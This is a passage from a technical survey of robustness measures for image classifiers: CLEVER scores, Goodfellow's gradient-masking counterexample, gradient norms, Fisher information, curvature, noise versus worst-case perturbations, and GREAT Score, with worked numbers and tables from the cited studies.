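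The table gives average ℓ2 distances. In the last two columns, the change has to produce the class that the network considered least likely.

| Network | Attack, any class | CLEVER, any class | Attack, least likely | CLEVER, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 2.575 | 1.409 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 2.377 | 1.257 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 2.644 | 1.532 |
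| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 1.123 | 0.620 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.836 | 0.156 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 2.065 | 0.347 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.407 | 0.140 |
| Inception-v3 | – | – | 0.628 | 0.524 |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 0.767 | 0.357 |
| MobileNet | – | – | 0.837 | 0.617 |

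The untargeted scores are all below the attack distances, as lower bounds should be. For the undefended convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the score is 0.072 and the attack distance 0.195, so if the estimate is right, the average minimum distortion lies between the two. The three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks rank in the same order by score and by attack distance. On MNIST, however, the bounded ReLU raised the untargeted score from 0.721 to 0.833 but lowered the attack distance from 1.500 to 1.337.

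In ℓ∞ the scores were much further below the distortions that the attacks needed. For the undefended convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the untargeted score was 0.002, while an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method needed a distortion of 0.018. The sampling radius may be partly responsible. The paper treats 1 as the largest possible ℓ∞ change to a picture, so a ball of radius 5 consists almost entirely of points that are not valid pictures, and the network may be steeper there.

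The researchers also tried an older extreme-value method, which uses the slopes between pairs of sampled points instead of gradient norms. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 network and the least likely class, it gave an average ℓ2 score of 2.630, three times the attack distance. The line between two random points in 3,072 dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is far below the steepest slope.

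Weng and colleagues suggested that a large gap between the score and an attack's distance may mean that a better attack exists, but a loose score would produce the same gap. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), by a team that included several of CLEVER's developers, gives an example where the exact minimum distortion is known. For a small MNIST network under an ℓ∞ threat model, the exact minimum was 0.0777, while the average CLEVER score was 0.0428 and the average attack distance was 0.0806. The attack distance was only 4% too high, so almost the whole gap came from the score.

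### Scores above a known upper bound

For the MNIST network with bounded ReLU and the least likely class as the target, the average score is 3.312, but the attack succeeded at an average distance of 2.349. The score estimates a lower bound on the distance of any successful attack, so it is too high here. Since the score is the margin divided by the estimated local Lipschitz constant, that estimate must have been too small. For an image with these average values, the true constant would have to be at least 1.41 times the estimate.

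Weng and colleagues report ℓ2 results for 11 networks with three kinds of target (the least likely class, a random class and the runner-up). In five of these 33 comparisons, the average score exceeds the average Carlini–Wagner distance. Three involve the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, and the other two involve the networks with one hidden layer when the target was the runner-up. For the one-hidden-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average score for the runner-up was 0.599, while the average attack distance was 0.262. This network's scores were nearly the same for all three kinds of target, although the attack needed changes more than four times as large for the least likely class as for the runner-up.

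The trouble with bounded ReLU probably arises because its units are flat both below zero and above the cap. Points far from the image may push many units past the cap, which makes the gradients there small. This network also had the lowest pass rate on the goodness-of-fit test, and its score kept changing as the researchers added more batches, both of which were warning signs.

Averages can also hide errors on single images. For Inception-v3, the ℓ2 score exceeded the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack on 25% of images with the least likely class as the target, 23% with a random class and 15% with the runner-up. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the Inception-v3 excesses were fairly small. But the real error rates may be higher, because a score can be below the attack's distance and still exceed the true minimum distortion.

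### Comparison with exact Lipschitz constants

On small networks, researchers can check the estimate against the exact local Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, treat each ReLU as either on or off and use an integer-programming solver to find the combination of states with the largest gradient. They computed the constant within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 from the input for networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguish the digits 1 and 7.

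The largest gradient among randomly sampled points was on average 42% below the true constant. CLEVER's estimate was 37% below it, so the extreme-value fit removed only a small part of the sampling error. An estimate 37% too low makes the resulting radius 59% too large. On networks trained on synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, while the sampled maximum was 33% too low. Because the fit can err in either direction, a fixed safety factor cannot correct for it.

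At this scale, CLEVER was only about three times as fast as the exact calculation, taking about 21 seconds per digit network compared with 69. A relaxed version of the integer program gave a guaranteed upper bound in 0.2 seconds. That bound was 39% too high, an error about as large as CLEVER's but in the safe direction. On the synthetic data, however, the relaxed program's bound was 362% too high.

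Jordan and Dimakis also proved that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate these constants to within a factor that grows slightly more slowly than the size of the network. The weaker assumption that P ≠ NP is enough, because the graph problem used in the proof is just as hard to approximate under it. The limit doesn't apply to sampling, which doesn't guarantee how accurate its estimates are.

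*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER with a method that also accounts for rounding errors. The networks had one input and one hidden layer and learned to fit 11 data points. CLEVER's estimates of the constant were on average about 1% too low. But at one stage in training a network with 3,000 units, CLEVER estimated the constant at about 127 when the true value was 2.45, which would have made the score about 50 times too small. With only one input, many batches can include a point on the steepest piece of the network, so the problem of identical maxima described above may have distorted the fit.

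The same paper includes a case where CLEVER did better than its rivals. The researchers chose a tiny region where two units of a small network switch on or off. CLEVER's estimate there was 13% too low, while a program implementing Jordan and Dimakis's exact method gave a result 87% too low because of rounding errors, which the proof of the method does not cover.

For larger networks there is usually no exact value to compare with. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe CLEVER's estimates as scalable and often tight, but without formal certificates. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* replaced the sampling with Fast-Lip, a method that calculates bounds on each component of the gradient over the whole ball. On the small MNIST network above, Fast-Lip certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0270, about a third of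 the exact minimum distortion and 37% less than the CLEVER score.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that CLEVER has the same weakness as the attacks it was meant to replace. His counterexample is an ordinary, vulnerable network whose input is first rounded to a fixed set of levels. With 255 steps between 0 and 1, this is the same rounding as in an ordinary digital picture, so it hardly affects the network's answers or its adversarial examples. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never falls exactly on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and the network receives the highest possible score, R.

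One objection is that a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory does not apply to it. Goodfellow answered this by replacing each jump with a steep but continuous ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, as the theory requires, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a point on one as small as desired.

A classifier with one input shows the effect. Its margin is g(x) = x and the starting point is x = 1, so the boundary is 1 away. If x is now rounded in steps of 0.1, with ramps that take up a millionth of each step, the slope on a ramp is a million. Dividing the margin by the true Lipschitz constant then certifies a radius of one millionth, which is correct but useless because the boundary is still about 1 away. But 512,000 random points miss every ramp in about 60% of runs, and the score is then 5, about five times the true distance.

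Fooling the score in this way is harder with pictures. Goodfellow's illustration uses ramps a fifth as wide as the steps. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture passed through such a staircase, about 600 of them would be on a ramp at any sampled point, and the sampled gradients would be larger than before rather than zero. For most runs to miss every ramp, the ramps would have to take up roughly a ten-billionth of each step, which is narrower than standard 32-bit numbers can represent. However, Goodfellow noted that the staircase can go anywhere in the network. If it were applied to a single internal value, much wider ramps would be enough to fool the score.

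He also argued that the distinction between jumps and ramps does not hold on a real computer. Because computers round every number, any function that isn't constant changes in small jumps. A sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, can have an output so close to 0 or 1 that its computed gradient is exactly zero. CLEVER cannot detect such problems and still returns a score, so a user cannot tell whether a high score means that the network is robust or that the estimate has failed. Finding an adversarial example within the scored distance would show that the estimate has failed, but that again requires an attack.

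### The developers' reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that these concerns "can be safely eliminated". They first pointed out that they always compute CLEVER from the logits, before the softmax. This deals with saturation in the softmax, because rescaling the logits leaves the score unchanged, but sigmoid units inside the network can still saturate.

They also argued that sampling many points around the input is likely to escape any small region where the gradients are masked. This is reasonable for a defence that flattens the network only near the input, but sampling doesn't help against a staircase function, which is flat almost everywhere.

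For layers with no useful gradient, Weng and colleagues adopted a technique that Athalye and colleagues had used to break defences. The program runs the layer normally when computing the network's output, but treats the layer's output as equal to its input when computing gradients. This is a good approximation when the two are close, as with rounding. Weng and colleagues tested the technique on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two such layers, one that reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3 and one that applied JPEG compression. The missing gradients would have distorted the original score, but they did not inflate the extended one, which averaged 19% to 28% lower with these layers than without them.

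This handles the original staircase if the user knows it is there. Weng and colleagues stressed that CLEVER is meant for designers who have full knowledge of their network. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows what is hiding the gradients may be able to remove it and get a reasonable estimate. The experiments did not include the narrow ramps. A ramp has an ordinary gradient at almost every point, so the software raises no error and the user gets no sign that the technique is needed.

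The substitution also means that the score estimates the slope of only the network behind the rounding layer, so the margin-over-Lipschitz theorem no longer covers the whole system. Reducing a colour value to 3 bits leaves steps of 32 brightness levels. If a value sits at the edge of a step, changing it by one level can move the network's input by 32 levels, or 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. That jump alone exceeds 0.102, the average ℓ2 score for the runner-up class with 3-bit colour.

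The second extension uses curvature. For networks whose second derivatives exist, which excludes ReLU networks, let γ be the margin over the rival class, b the norm of its gradient at the input and a the largest norm within the ball of its matrix of second derivatives. A change of size r can then lower the margin by at most br + ½ar², so the prediction is safe up to

r = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a,

or R if that is smaller. The user computes b exactly and needs sampling and extreme value theory only for a. If γ = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, the radius is 0.62.

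Weng and colleagues compared the two versions on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The second-order score was higher for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up, but for only 24% when the target was random. Both averages were well below the attack distances. If the constants were exact, a user could safely take the higher of the two scores, since both would be valid lower bounds, but with estimated constants this makes an overestimate more likely. Goodfellow's objection also applies to the second-order version, because the flat parts of a staircase have no curvature. If the sampling misses every ramp, a and b are both zero, and the score is again the maximum.

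## Gradient norms and Fisher information as measures of local sensitivity

CLEVER samples up to 512,000 gradients around an input to estimate a safe distance. A simpler approach measures how sensitive the network is at the input itself. This gives no safe distance, but it needs so few gradients that researchers can average the result over many images and compare whole networks. Two such measures are the size of the loss gradient and the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the network's output probabilities change as the input changes.

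### First-order vulnerability

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the network's probability for the correct class. A small change δ to the input raises this loss by approximately ∇L·δ, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the size of δ is limited to ε, Hölder's inequality gives the largest possible rise in this approximation as ε times the gradient's dual norm. This is ε‖∇L‖₁ for an ℓ∞ limit and ε‖∇L‖₂ for an ℓ2 limit. The average of this quantity over many inputs is the network's first-order vulnerability.

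Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use the gradient norm of the loss to approximate adversarial damage, the average rise in the loss under the worst allowed change to each input. They distinguish damage from adversarial vulnerability, the share of inputs for which some allowed change would alter the prediction. The two can differ because a change to the input can raise the loss without altering the predicted class. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, call such changes pseudo-attacks.

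The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) classifies a point correctly with a margin of 2. The loss gradient there is the negative of the margin's gradient, multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. That probability is 0.119, so the loss gradient's ℓ1 norm is 0.119 × 7 = 0.83, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 should raise the loss by about 0.083. With more classes, the loss gradient is the negative sum of the margin gradients for the wrong classes, each weighted by that class's probability.

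### Why vulnerability grows with the number of inputs

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that a linear classifier's vulnerability grows in proportion to d, the number of inputs. If a typical weight has size w, an ℓ∞ change of ε can shift the score by about εdw. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that w also depends on d. Before training, the weights are drawn at random with a variance of about 1/d, which keeps the typical size of the score the same for any d. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the shift is about ε√d. Going from a 32 × 32 colour image to a 256 × 256 one multiplies d by 64 and the shift by 8. The growth is the same under an ℓ2 limit if the change per pixel stays constant, because changing every input by ε produces a perturbation of length ε√d.

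They proved that deep ReLU networks behave the same way at initialization. The derivative of a score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths through the network from that pixel to the score. Each path on which every unit is active contributes the product of its weights. The weights are random with mean zero, so the cross-terms between different paths average out, and the expected square of the derivative is the sum of the paths' expected squares. Each unit with n inputs has weights of variance 2/n, and ReLU switches it off half the time, so it contributes a factor of 1/n to a path's expected square. With hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, each path's expected square is 1/(d × 100 × 50). There are 100 × 50 paths from each pixel, so the expected square of the derivative is 1/d. The layer widths cancel at any depth. A typical derivative is therefore 1/√d, as in the linear case.

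Almost all common architectures without shortcut connections approximately meet the theorem's conditions. Average pooling, which replaces a block of n values with their mean, is an exception because its weights are 1/n instead of about 1/√n. The theory predicts smaller gradients for networks that use it. In tests on CIFAR-10, these networks were more robust after training than networks that shrank the image in other ways, but by less than the theory predicted.

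A large gradient at one point does not guarantee an adversarial example nearby, because the gradient could shrink as the input moves away from that point. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, ruled this out for random convolutional networks with two classes, where the sign of a single score decides the class. They showed that, with high probability, the score at the input has absolute value at most a constant a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient for that distance shifts the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, enough to change its sign. A single gradient step also works, with length about ‖x‖/√d times a constant that depends on the architecture. Even a random linear classifier requires a change of this length, up to a constant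 factor. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

### What happens after training

These results describe untrained networks, but training doesn't remove the vulnerability if it barely moves the weights. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proved that two-layer networks trained this way remain vulnerable to a single gradient step of about ‖x‖/√d. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, found that such training can even reduce robustness when the random initial weights are badly scaled.

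For ordinary training, the evidence is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, using gradient penalties, adversarial training and Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty at various strengths. They attacked each network with PGD, allowing changes of up to 0.5% of the brightness range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. Networks with the same average gradient norm were nearly equally vulnerable, regardless of the training method. Vulnerability differed under other attacks, including DeepFool, but still rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

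The theory also predicts that adversarial training with small changes is equivalent to a gradient penalty. Training on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures minimises the average of the two losses, which for small ε is L + (ε/2)‖∇L‖ in the dual norm. As predicted, the two kinds of training gave nearly identical results. Wang (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, reports that a gradient penalty can also work on ImageNet. It reached 52% robust accuracy, against 56% for the best adversarial training with three-step PGD, and needed 60% of the computation.

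To test the effect of dimension, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. After ordinary training, the average gradient norm still grew in proportion to the square root of the input dimension d, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information and makes the task no harder, and a network could keep its ℓ1 gradient norm the same at every size by spreading each original weight evenly over the copies. The extra vulnerability therefore came from what the networks had learned, not from the pictures. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on d and eventually removed it, although by then accuracy had begun to fall.

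After about 50 epochs, gradient norms on the training images fell steadily and no longer depended on d, while those on the test images kept rising and grew with √d. Test accuracy was still improving, so the last gains came with a large rise in vulnerability. Gradient norms measured on training data can therefore make a network look much more robust than it is on new images.

### The Fisher information matrix

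The loss gradient depends on which class is correct. The Fisher information matrix does not, because it compares the network's output probabilities before and after a change. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ pₖ(x)[log pₖ(x) − log pₖ(x + δ)],

where pₖ is the probability of class k. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise.

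For a small δ, the second-order expansion of log pₖ(x + δ) is

log pₖ(x) + δᵀ∇log pₖ + ½δᵀ(∇²log pₖ)δ,

where ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives. The first term cancels in the KL formula. The second term, averaged over the classes with weights pₖ, gives Σpₖ∇log pₖ = Σ∇pₖ. This is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. For the same reason, the weighted average of the second derivatives reduces to −F, where

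F = Σ pₖ(∇log pₖ)(∇log pₖ)ᵀ

is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. This leaves

KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ.

With two classes, F equals p(1 − p) times the matrix ∇g∇gᵀ, where g is the margin. For the classifier with weights (3, 4), F's largest eigenvalue on the decision boundary is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25. A step of length 0.1 from the boundary, perpendicular to it, should then produce a KL divergence of about ½ × 0.01 × 6.25 = 0.0313. The exact value is 0.0309.

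F also equals Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the scores. The middle matrix removes any change that all the scores share. In the earlier example with scores 100x₁ + x₂ and 100x₁ − x₂, the Jacobian amplifies x₁ most, but x₁ changes both scores equally, so F's top eigenvector is x₂, the direction that decides the prediction.

In general, the small change of a given length that produces the largest KL divergence lies along the top eigenvector of F, as Wei and colleagues show. F is symmetric, so any change δ splits into components aᵢ along perpendicular eigenvectors with eigenvalues λᵢ, and δᵀFδ = Σλᵢaᵢ². If δ has a fixed length ε, this sum is largest when δ lies entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The largest KL divergence is therefore about ½ε²λ₁.

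"Worst" here means only the largest change in the probabilities. The changes δ and −δ give the same approximate KL divergence, but in a two-class problem one of them makes the network more confident in its answer. With more classes, a change along the top eigenvector may mostly move probability between two classes that are both much less probable than the predicted class.

Power iteration finds this eigenvector by starting with some vector, multiplying it by F, rescaling it to length 1 and repeating. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the two components start out equal, the first is 4 times the second after one step and 1,024 times after five. The program never has to build F, which has about 23 billion entries for a 224 × 224 colour picture. With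 ten classes, multiplying a vector by F requires only the ten gradients ∇log pₖ and the class probabilities pₖ.

### Tests of the Fisher measure

Fisher information was used in this field before anyone proposed it as a general score for comparing networks. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) used the top eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix F as an attack and the eigenvalues as a sign of local vulnerability. Shen and Zhang (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information*, added the trace of F to the training loss. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it bounds the largest one.

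In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the largest eigenvalue of F, which is also its spectral norm ‖F‖, to compare networks. They reported the average of ‖F‖ over a set of images, which should be lower for a more robust network, and the average of 1/‖F‖, which should be higher. Each test used 500 images. For comparison, they ran PGD with a limit of 8/255 and the Carlini–Wagner attack, both for 20 steps. The table shows their results for four CIFAR-10 networks, all adversarially trained with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

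| Network | Average ‖F‖ | Average 1/‖F‖ | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

VGG16 ranks first for robustness in every column, but the order of the other models varies. The average of ‖F‖ ranks the vision transformer, ViT-B-16, above ResNet18, whereas the average of 1/‖F‖ and both attacks rank it below. Averaging reciprocals gives enormous weight to images where ‖F‖ is tiny. VGG16's average of 1/‖F‖ is 97,685.6, so at least one image must have had a norm of about 0.00001 or less, although the average norm was 0.09.

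Zhang and colleagues also report correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 across images between 1/‖F‖ and robustness based on a Lipschitz constant. However, they approximated that constant by the gradient at the input. Both quantities therefore come from the same derivatives, so some correlation is built in, and the result does not show that 1/‖F‖ agrees with robustness measured by attacks.

Other comparisons were less favourable. Adversarial training of ResNet18 with the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the average norm by 66% and that attack's success rate by 68%, but PGD's success rate fell by only 13%, to 87%. The measure also failed to rank datasets by how hard they were to attack. For ResNet18, the average norm was 5.95 on medical images and 1.11 on ImageNet, yet the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 37% of the medical images and 95% of the ImageNet ones. Computing the measure for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100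 also took about three times as long as running either attack.

A second version of the measure estimates ‖F‖ without gradients, from how the outputs change along random directions. In high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to the top eigenvector, so this version greatly underestimates the worst case. It gave 0.0056 for the medical images and 0.0032 for CIFAR-100, while the first version gave 5.95 and 0.73. Zhang and colleagues call the two versions consistent because both ranked these two datasets in the same order.

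They also derived a theoretical ranking of architectures from an upper bound,

‖F‖ ≤ max pₖ(1 − pₖ)‖J‖².

This bound is too small by a factor of two. With two equally likely classes and J equal to the identity matrix, F has 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are therefore 0 and 0.5, but the bound gives only 0.25. The proof in the paper's appendix includes the missing factor, and the corrected bound is exact in this case. The error doesn't affect the measured norms, which the researchers computed directly, or the ranking, because the factor is the same for every architecture.

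A more serious weakness is that the ranking bounds ‖J‖ by the product of the layers' norms, and this bound can be far looser for one network than for another. The theory ranks VGG16 as the second-least robust of the four networks, but VGG16 was the most robust in every column of the table. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to the trained weights and the data, and still describe the theoretical trend as largely consistent with their results.

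### Multiplying the scores by a constant

A more basic problem is that the loss gradient and the Fisher matrix both depend on the network's probabilities. Multiplying all of the network's scores by a positive constant moves no decision boundary, but it changes the probabilities and so can change both measures.

For the earlier classifier with weights (3, 4), a correctly classified point with margin 1 is 0.2 from the decision boundary in ℓ2. Multiplying the scores by α multiplies the margin and its gradient by α, and the probability of the wrong class becomes p = 1/(1 + e^α). The loss gradient is proportional to αp, and ‖F‖ is 25α²p(1 − p).

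| Multiplier α | ℓ2 norm of loss gradient | ‖F‖ | Margin divided by Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 9 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.2 |

At large multipliers, the wrong class's probability falls exponentially, faster than the scores grow, so both measures approach zero. They also approach zero at very small multipliers, where the probabilities barely change with the input. Between α = 1 and α = 2, the loss gradient falls while ‖F‖ doubles, so the two measures rank the two versions' vulnerability in opposite orders. The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant stays at 0.2, the exact distance, because α cancels.

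Averages can also mislead. At a misclassified point, the loss gradient grows in proportion to α, so a few errors can dominate its average. ‖F‖ approaches zero at misclassified points too, but it grows with α² on the decision boundary. As α rises, the band of inputs with a large ‖F‖ narrows, and a sample of 500 images becomes more likely to miss it. The sample average can then be close to zero while the average over all possible inputs is growing.

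Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noted that rescaling the weights affects the loss but not the decisions. The close match they found between gradient norms and vulnerability probably depended on comparing networks with the same architecture and similar training, whose scores had similar scales. Zhang and colleagues treat the dependence on probabilities as an advantage and describe regions of high confidence as stable and robust, but the example shows that high confidence may reflect only the scale of the scores. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues measured an average norm of 0.01 for ResNet18, which they attributed partly to very certain outputs. PGD succeeded on only 2% of those images, so the network may have been robust, but the small norm alone could not have shown that.

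Scaling problems also arise in practice. According to *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022), weights that keep growing during training can make the loss gradient vanish. Croce and Hein added a second loss to AutoAttack to handle cases like the CIFAR-10 network whose large scores defeated PGD. This loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so any common multiplier cancels. AutoAttack's search for the smallest successful change, introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), avoids the problem by using differences between scores instead of the loss.

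### What curvature adds

Even without rescaling, a gradient describes the loss accurately only for very small changes. In the first example of this section, the linear formula predicted a rise of 0.083, but the loss rose by 0.114, even though the classifier is linear. The loss curves upwards because the gradient grows as the classifier becomes less certain. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in trained networks. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, gradient norms at the original images were on average only half as large as at points between those images and their adversarial versions, so the linear formula accounted for about half of the increase in loss.

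The second-order approximation adds ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A ReLU network's scores are linear near almost every input, so the loss's local curvature comes entirely from the softmax, and H equals F. In the example, this term adds 0.026 and brings the predicted rise to 0.109.

Curvature can matter more than the gradient. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) shows that when two networks have the same loss and gradient at an input, the one with higher curvature has closer adversarial examples. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 to change the prediction and its slope at the input is 1. Without curvature, the required distance is 1, but with a curvature of 8 it is 0.39. If the slope is zero, first-order vulnerability is zero, but with a curvature of 8 the required distance is only 0.5. The paper also reports that adversarial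 training lowers the curvature of the loss.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) accounts for all the higher-order terms with a single quantity γ, the largest gap between the loss L and its linear approximation within the allowed region. A perturbation δ in that region changes the loss by at most |δ·∇L| + γ. This bound holds for any differentiable loss, but the researchers estimated γ with 50 steps of PGD, so the estimate depends on an attack and may miss the largest gap.

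The curvature of the loss also changes when the scores are multiplied by a constant, so the margin's curvature is a better guide. Multiplying the scores scales the margin, its gradient and its curvature equally, which leaves the estimated distance unchanged. Individual scores can curve sharply without harm if they curve together, because only the difference between them affects the decision. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) extended Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem to include the margin's curvature explicitly.

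The activation function affects how much a network curves. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that the input Hessian of a two-layer network depends directly on the activation's second derivative, and that activations with high curvature gave larger Hessian eigenvalues. A ReLU network is linear on each of its pieces, so its margin has zero curvature at almost every input, even if its slope changes sharply a short distance away. This may explain why Wang found that gradient penalties work much better with smooth activations, since a small gradient at one point of a ReLU network gives no information about the neighbouring linear pieces.

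## Scores for a whole distribution and the probability of failure

The measures described so far apply to a network near a single input, and researchers usually average them over a set of images. This average is easy to confuse with the probability of an error, but they are two of four distinct kinds of quantity. The first is the minimum distortion at a single input, which measures the worst case there. The second is the average minimum distortion over all the inputs the network might receive. The third is the probability that a random change to a given input causes an error, and the fourth is the probability that the network gets a randomly drawn input wrong.

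Suppose a classifier has a 1% chance of getting a random picture wrong, and every picture it gets right has a minimum distortion of 0.2. The median minimum distortion is then 0.2, and the mean is 0.198 if errors count as zero. If the decision boundary near a correctly classified picture is flat, a random change of length 0.2 has practically no chance of causing an error, even though a worst-case change of that length can cause one.

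### Random noise and the worst case

Only the component of a change perpendicular to a flat boundary brings an input closer to it. In d dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has components whose squares add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. The component towards the boundary is therefore typically about 1/√d, and random noise has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to reach the boundary. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to worst-case changes.

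For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55.4. The undefended convolutional network in the CLEVER experiments had an average attack distance of 0.195. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, moves each colour value by about 0.9 brightness steps out of 255. Random noise 55.4 times as long moves each value by about 50 steps, which is easy to see.

Shorter Gaussian noise rarely crosses a flat boundary. When its typical length is 10 times that of the worst-case change, it crosses about once in 67 million draws. At 20 times, it crosses in 0.3% of draws, and at 55.4 times, in 16%.

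An attacker who controls only part of the noise can succeed with a much smaller change than fully random noise requires. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an attacker who can choose the worst change within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. Such a subspace captures about m/d of the squared length of the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, so the shortest successful change within it is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. For a 31-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, that is about 10 times as long.

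Fawzi and colleagues proved that the same rule holds approximately for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They measured curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary from either side without crossing it. With m = d/100, the ball's radius must be at least 500 times the minimum distortion. Without such a condition the rule can fail completely. For example, if the boundary were a sphere centred on the input, it would be equally far away in every direction, so random noise would be as dangerous as an attack.

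The rule fitted real networks well. For four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the average distance within a random subspace of d/100 dimensions was 4% to 10% above the prediction. However, the researchers found both distances with a method similar to DeepFool, so the comparison depends on an attack. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise.

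### How GREAT Score works

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) estimates the average worst case over all the pictures a network might receive, not just those in a test set. Because the distribution of real pictures is unknown, it uses a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures, as a stand-in.

The program picks a class y at random and draws a list z of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. The generator G turns these into a picture of that class. The classifier then processes the picture once, and a sigmoid or softmax converts its scores into confidences fₖ between 0 and 1. The picture's local score is

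√(π/2) · max{f_y(G(z)) − max f_k(G(z)), 0},

where the inner maximum covers every class k other than y. A misclassified picture therefore scores zero. If the correct class has a confidence of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.5, the local score is 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.50. GREAT Score is the average of the local scores, and Li and colleagues present it as a lower bound on the average ℓ2 minimum distortion.

This is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, but the constant is the same for every network. It comes from Stein's lemma, a result about averages over Gaussian noise. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, however steep, and let H(x) be the average of h(x + noise), where the noise has standard deviation 1. By the lemma, the slope of H in any direction is the average of the product of h(x + noise) and the noise's component in that direction. Since h never exceeds 1 and the component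 has an average absolute value of √(2/π), the slope is at most √(2/π), about 0.80. Dividing the margin by this number multiplies it by √(π/2).

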